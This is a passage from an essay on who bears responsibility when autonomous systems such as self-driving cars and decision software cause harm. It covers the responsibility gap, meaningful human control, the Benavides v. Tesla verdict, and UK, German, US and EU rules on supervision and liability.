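Removing the supervisor raises the opposite worry, that nobody will be responsible. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) is the standard statement of this argument. Ordinarily a manufacturer specifies what a machine will do. The user is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

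A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's managers had not chosen those settings. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, because responsibility requires control and nobody had enough of it. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

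He also considers having an expert approve every decision. He rejects this as self-defeating for one of his examples, software that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check each diagnosis, the clinic would not need the software.

One reply is that somebody chose to switch the machine on. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. Although the commander could not foresee that particular error, anyone who activates a system knowing that it will act alone can foresee that it may make errors, and can therefore be blamed for one. Kiener (2025) goes further, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility because many people share it. Matthias had partly conceded this, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a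 proper warning.

The reply works well for careless deployment. There was no gap in Tempe, because investigators could trace each of the software's failures to a decision at Uber. The reply works less well when a company has been careful. Suppose a robotaxi firm has tested its cars thoroughly and they have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but one of them kills somebody in a way no engineer anticipated. The firm knew its cars would eventually kill someone, just as a large bus company knows its buses will. It should pay compensation and find the cause, but it is not obvious that anyone deserves punishment. A gap in blame can therefore remain even when the law ensures compensation. Matthias thought this acceptable for ordinary accidents that are nobody's fault, where society spreads the cost through insurance and taxes.

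### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent the gap. They start from a principle in the debate on autonomous weapons, that people must keep "meaningful human control", and set two conditions for such control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Uber's car did not meet it. Everyone involved would have wanted the car to brake for a person in the road, whether or not there was a marked crossing, but the software could not reliably respond to that reason.

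The second condition, tracing, is that someone can trace what the system did back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, quotes a fuller version, in which that person must also have "a proper moral understanding" of the system. Probably no one at Uber had this understanding. The head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management, and the company had no safety division to consider the combined effect of losing the Volvo's brakes and the second employee.

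Neither condition requires a supervisor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that a person can be present without being in control, because they may have too little information or too few options to make a difference. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that this is especially likely when the machine works faster than a person can follow. A supervised car might therefore not be under meaningful human control, while an unsupervised one could be if its makers understood it well and built it to respond to the right reasons.

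The conditions leave designers with difficult choices about whose reasons count. A passenger may want to arrive quickly while a pedestrian wants the car to wait. A company could also satisfy the second condition on paper by naming a responsible manager but giving that manager no time or authority. The test of fair blame has to apply to the manager too, or the manager will become the new crumple zone.

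### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has since divided the blame for a crash between the manufacturer of a driver-assistance system and the driver who was supposed to be supervising it. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing with her beside the SUV.

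In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The two compensation awards are Tesla's 33% share of total compensation of about $129 million.

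Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that his foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on such a road and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. The split fits the test of fair blame reasonably well. McGee had a clear view, a brake pedal and a duty to watch, while only Tesla could decide where Autopilot would work and how closely it would monitor the driver.

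In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the judgment reversed. Failing that, they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

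The verdict binds no other court and may not survive the appeal, but it shows that telling the driver to keep watching does not guarantee that a manufacturer will escape liability. Because a jury has to divide the fault anew in each case, drivers and manufacturers are left unsure of their duties beforehand. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a proposal by Rachum-Twaig and Perl to create a legal role of "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the car supplied adequate alerts and information. This would write part of the test of fair blame into law. It would be most useful where the car can detect that it is in difficulty. Uber's software gave Vasquez no useful warning because it did not correctly identify what its sensors picked up, and a rule of this kind would have to hold the manufacturer liable for such failures to warn.

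### How British law transfers the duties

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out, before any crash happens, which cars count as self-driving. A car can qualify only if it can travel safely and legally while no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that relies on a driver to watch it, or on a remote employee to brake in time, does not qualify, however well it steers. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it needs supervision.

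Every self-driving car must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

In on-call operation, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, that person cannot be prosecuted for offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge must still be licensed, sober and ready to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

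An unsupervised journey has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee it. The operator must detect and respond to problems, for example by getting help to a car that has broken down. Many of the driver's duties therefore pass to a named company. The authorised entity and the operator can be fined and can lose their authorisation or licence, and they commit a crime if they withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false safety information.

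Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first, without proof that anyone was negligent. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force, so the courts have not yet tested it. The government has been aiming to bring the rest into force in the second half of 2027.

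### The same crash under three arrangements

Suppose that a car is driving itself along a British motorway at night when it fails to recognise a broken-down van in its lane. It issues no takeover request, nobody touches the controls, and the collision injures the van's driver. The consequences would depend on the arrangement:

| | Supervised | On-call | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the driving | Driver | Authorised entity | Authorised entity |
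| Possible driving offence by the person aboard | Careless or dangerous driving | None | None |
| Who compensates the van's driver first | Driver's insurer, if the driver was negligent | Car's insurer, without proof of negligence | Car's insurer, without proof of negligence |
| Likely action against companies | Recall, or a claim for a defective product | Order to correct the fault, fine, or loss of authorisation | The same, and action against the operator if it responded badly |

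If a car made the same mistake in both cases, a driver supervising the car who was looking at a phone could go to prison for it, while a user-in-charge who was watching a film on the car's screen would have done nothing wrong. This is fair because the law required the driver to watch the road but allowed the user-in-charge not to.

If the on-call car instead recognises the van and issues a takeover request, the user-in-charge stays immune only for a set period. After that, he or she has the legal duties of a driver again, even without having touched the wheel, and could be prosecuted for what happens next. The Act also requires the car to deal safely with a person who fails to respond, much as Regulation 157 requires a safe stop. If the car stopped badly, the authorised entity would be responsible.

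A moral crumple zone could reappear here, because the immunity ends when the car is already in trouble and some drivers will need longer than the period allows. A prosecutor should therefore ask whether the user-in-charge had enough time to understand the scene, not only whether the countdown had ended. A driver who had fallen asleep would have a much weaker defence than one who looked up at once and was still working out what was wrong.

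### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany is less generous to the on-call driver, who remains the driver in law even while looking away from the road.

For unsupervised vehicles, a 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor", who despite the title does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The supervisor provides remote assistance and must be able to switch the vehicle off from a distance and approve a manoeuvre when it cannot continue by itself. The vehicle must supply the information needed for the decision. If the approved manoeuvre would endanger somebody, the vehicle must not carry it out and must make a safe stop instead. Such a rule addresses the kind of failure that occurred in Austin, where a Waymo drove past a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no US federal standards for remote assistance.

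The vehicle's owner is liable for injuries without proof of fault, up to €10 million per accident, which is twice the ordinary limit. The owner must also take out liability insurance that covers the technical supervisor. This means an employee who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to pay damages personally, and the victim can still claim compensation.

### Who gets the ticket

Each American state decides who is responsible for a driverless car's traffic offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it.

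Since 1 July 2026, California's police have been able to send a driverless-car company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine, but the company must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the cars and can restrict or suspend them. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences, and Arizona lets police cite the company that runs the car. In Florida, the automated driving system counts as the operator while it is on. Florida's rule makes clear that the passenger is not driving, but a person or company still has to answer for the software because it cannot pay a fine or appear in court.

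California's approach probably has the most potential to improve safety. A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, and a fleet may repeat a mistake in thousands of cars. A regulator that receives every notice can see when a mistake is repeated and limit where the cars drive until the company corrects it. But if the regulator doesn't use this power, a company could collect notices without penalty.

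### The European rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on both the providers and the users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to defer to a machine.

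Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system, called the "deployer" in the Act. The deployer must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system performs, suspend its use if a serious risk appears, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

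These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The two articles do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

Together, the articles cover most of the test of fair blame. A recruiter who oversees the ranking software should have information about it, the ability to judge its output, and the authority to overrule it. Neither article specifies how much time the recruiter must have. Someone who gets twenty seconds for each of 500 applications could meet all the other conditions and still catch very few errors. A regulator could object that this is not effective oversight, but the Act does not set a share of errors that the overseer must catch,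 or require anyone to measure that share by planting errors.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that the directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it.

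Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer Matthias describes could therefore no longer defeat a claim just by showing that the machine had changed itself. The lift's manufacturer might still not be liable for the missed meeting, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss.

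The directive also changes how a supervisor's inattention affects a victim's compensation. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and may then try to recover a share from the careless person. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation. Under the directive, the manufacturer can still pay less if the injured person was careless, so a supervisor hurt while looking at a phone might recover little.

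*The Conscience Fallacy* praises both laws for tracing an action from provider to deployer to overseer and giving each the share of responsibility it can bear. Whether the laws achieve this in practice depends on how much the overseer can contribute.

### Does a duty to supervise do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks such duties can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He found research suggesting that people cannot do what these policies expect, since they often fail to recognise an algorithm's bad advice and sometimes overrule its good advice. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty or controversial system, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the human who makes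 the final decision.

A court that uses software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend might say that the judge is free to ignore the score. This does not address whether the court should use the score at all. If the score turns out to be biased, the vendor that supplied it and the judge who relied on it can blame each other.

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

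There is still a good argument for keeping the duties. If they were repealed, many of the systems would keep running with nobody checking them. People affected by a machine can appeal to someone who has legal authority to overrule it. The duty can also protect the overseer, because an employee whose employer must provide training and support has grounds to refuse a job that allows no time for checking. And supervision sometimes works. It probably would have worked in Tempe if Vasquez had been watching the road.

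Green's objection is strongest against policies that require only that a person be present. Such policies let an organisation claim the benefit of supervision without showing that it exists. His demand for evidence is compatible with keeping the duty and is the best way to improve it. An organisation that relies on a supervisor could be required to measure and publish the share of errors that person catches under normal working conditions. If it could not show that the supervisor makes a difference, the law could treat the system as unsupervised and hold the organisation responsible for the system's errors. Employers would then gain nothing by keeping a supervisor merely to take the blame.
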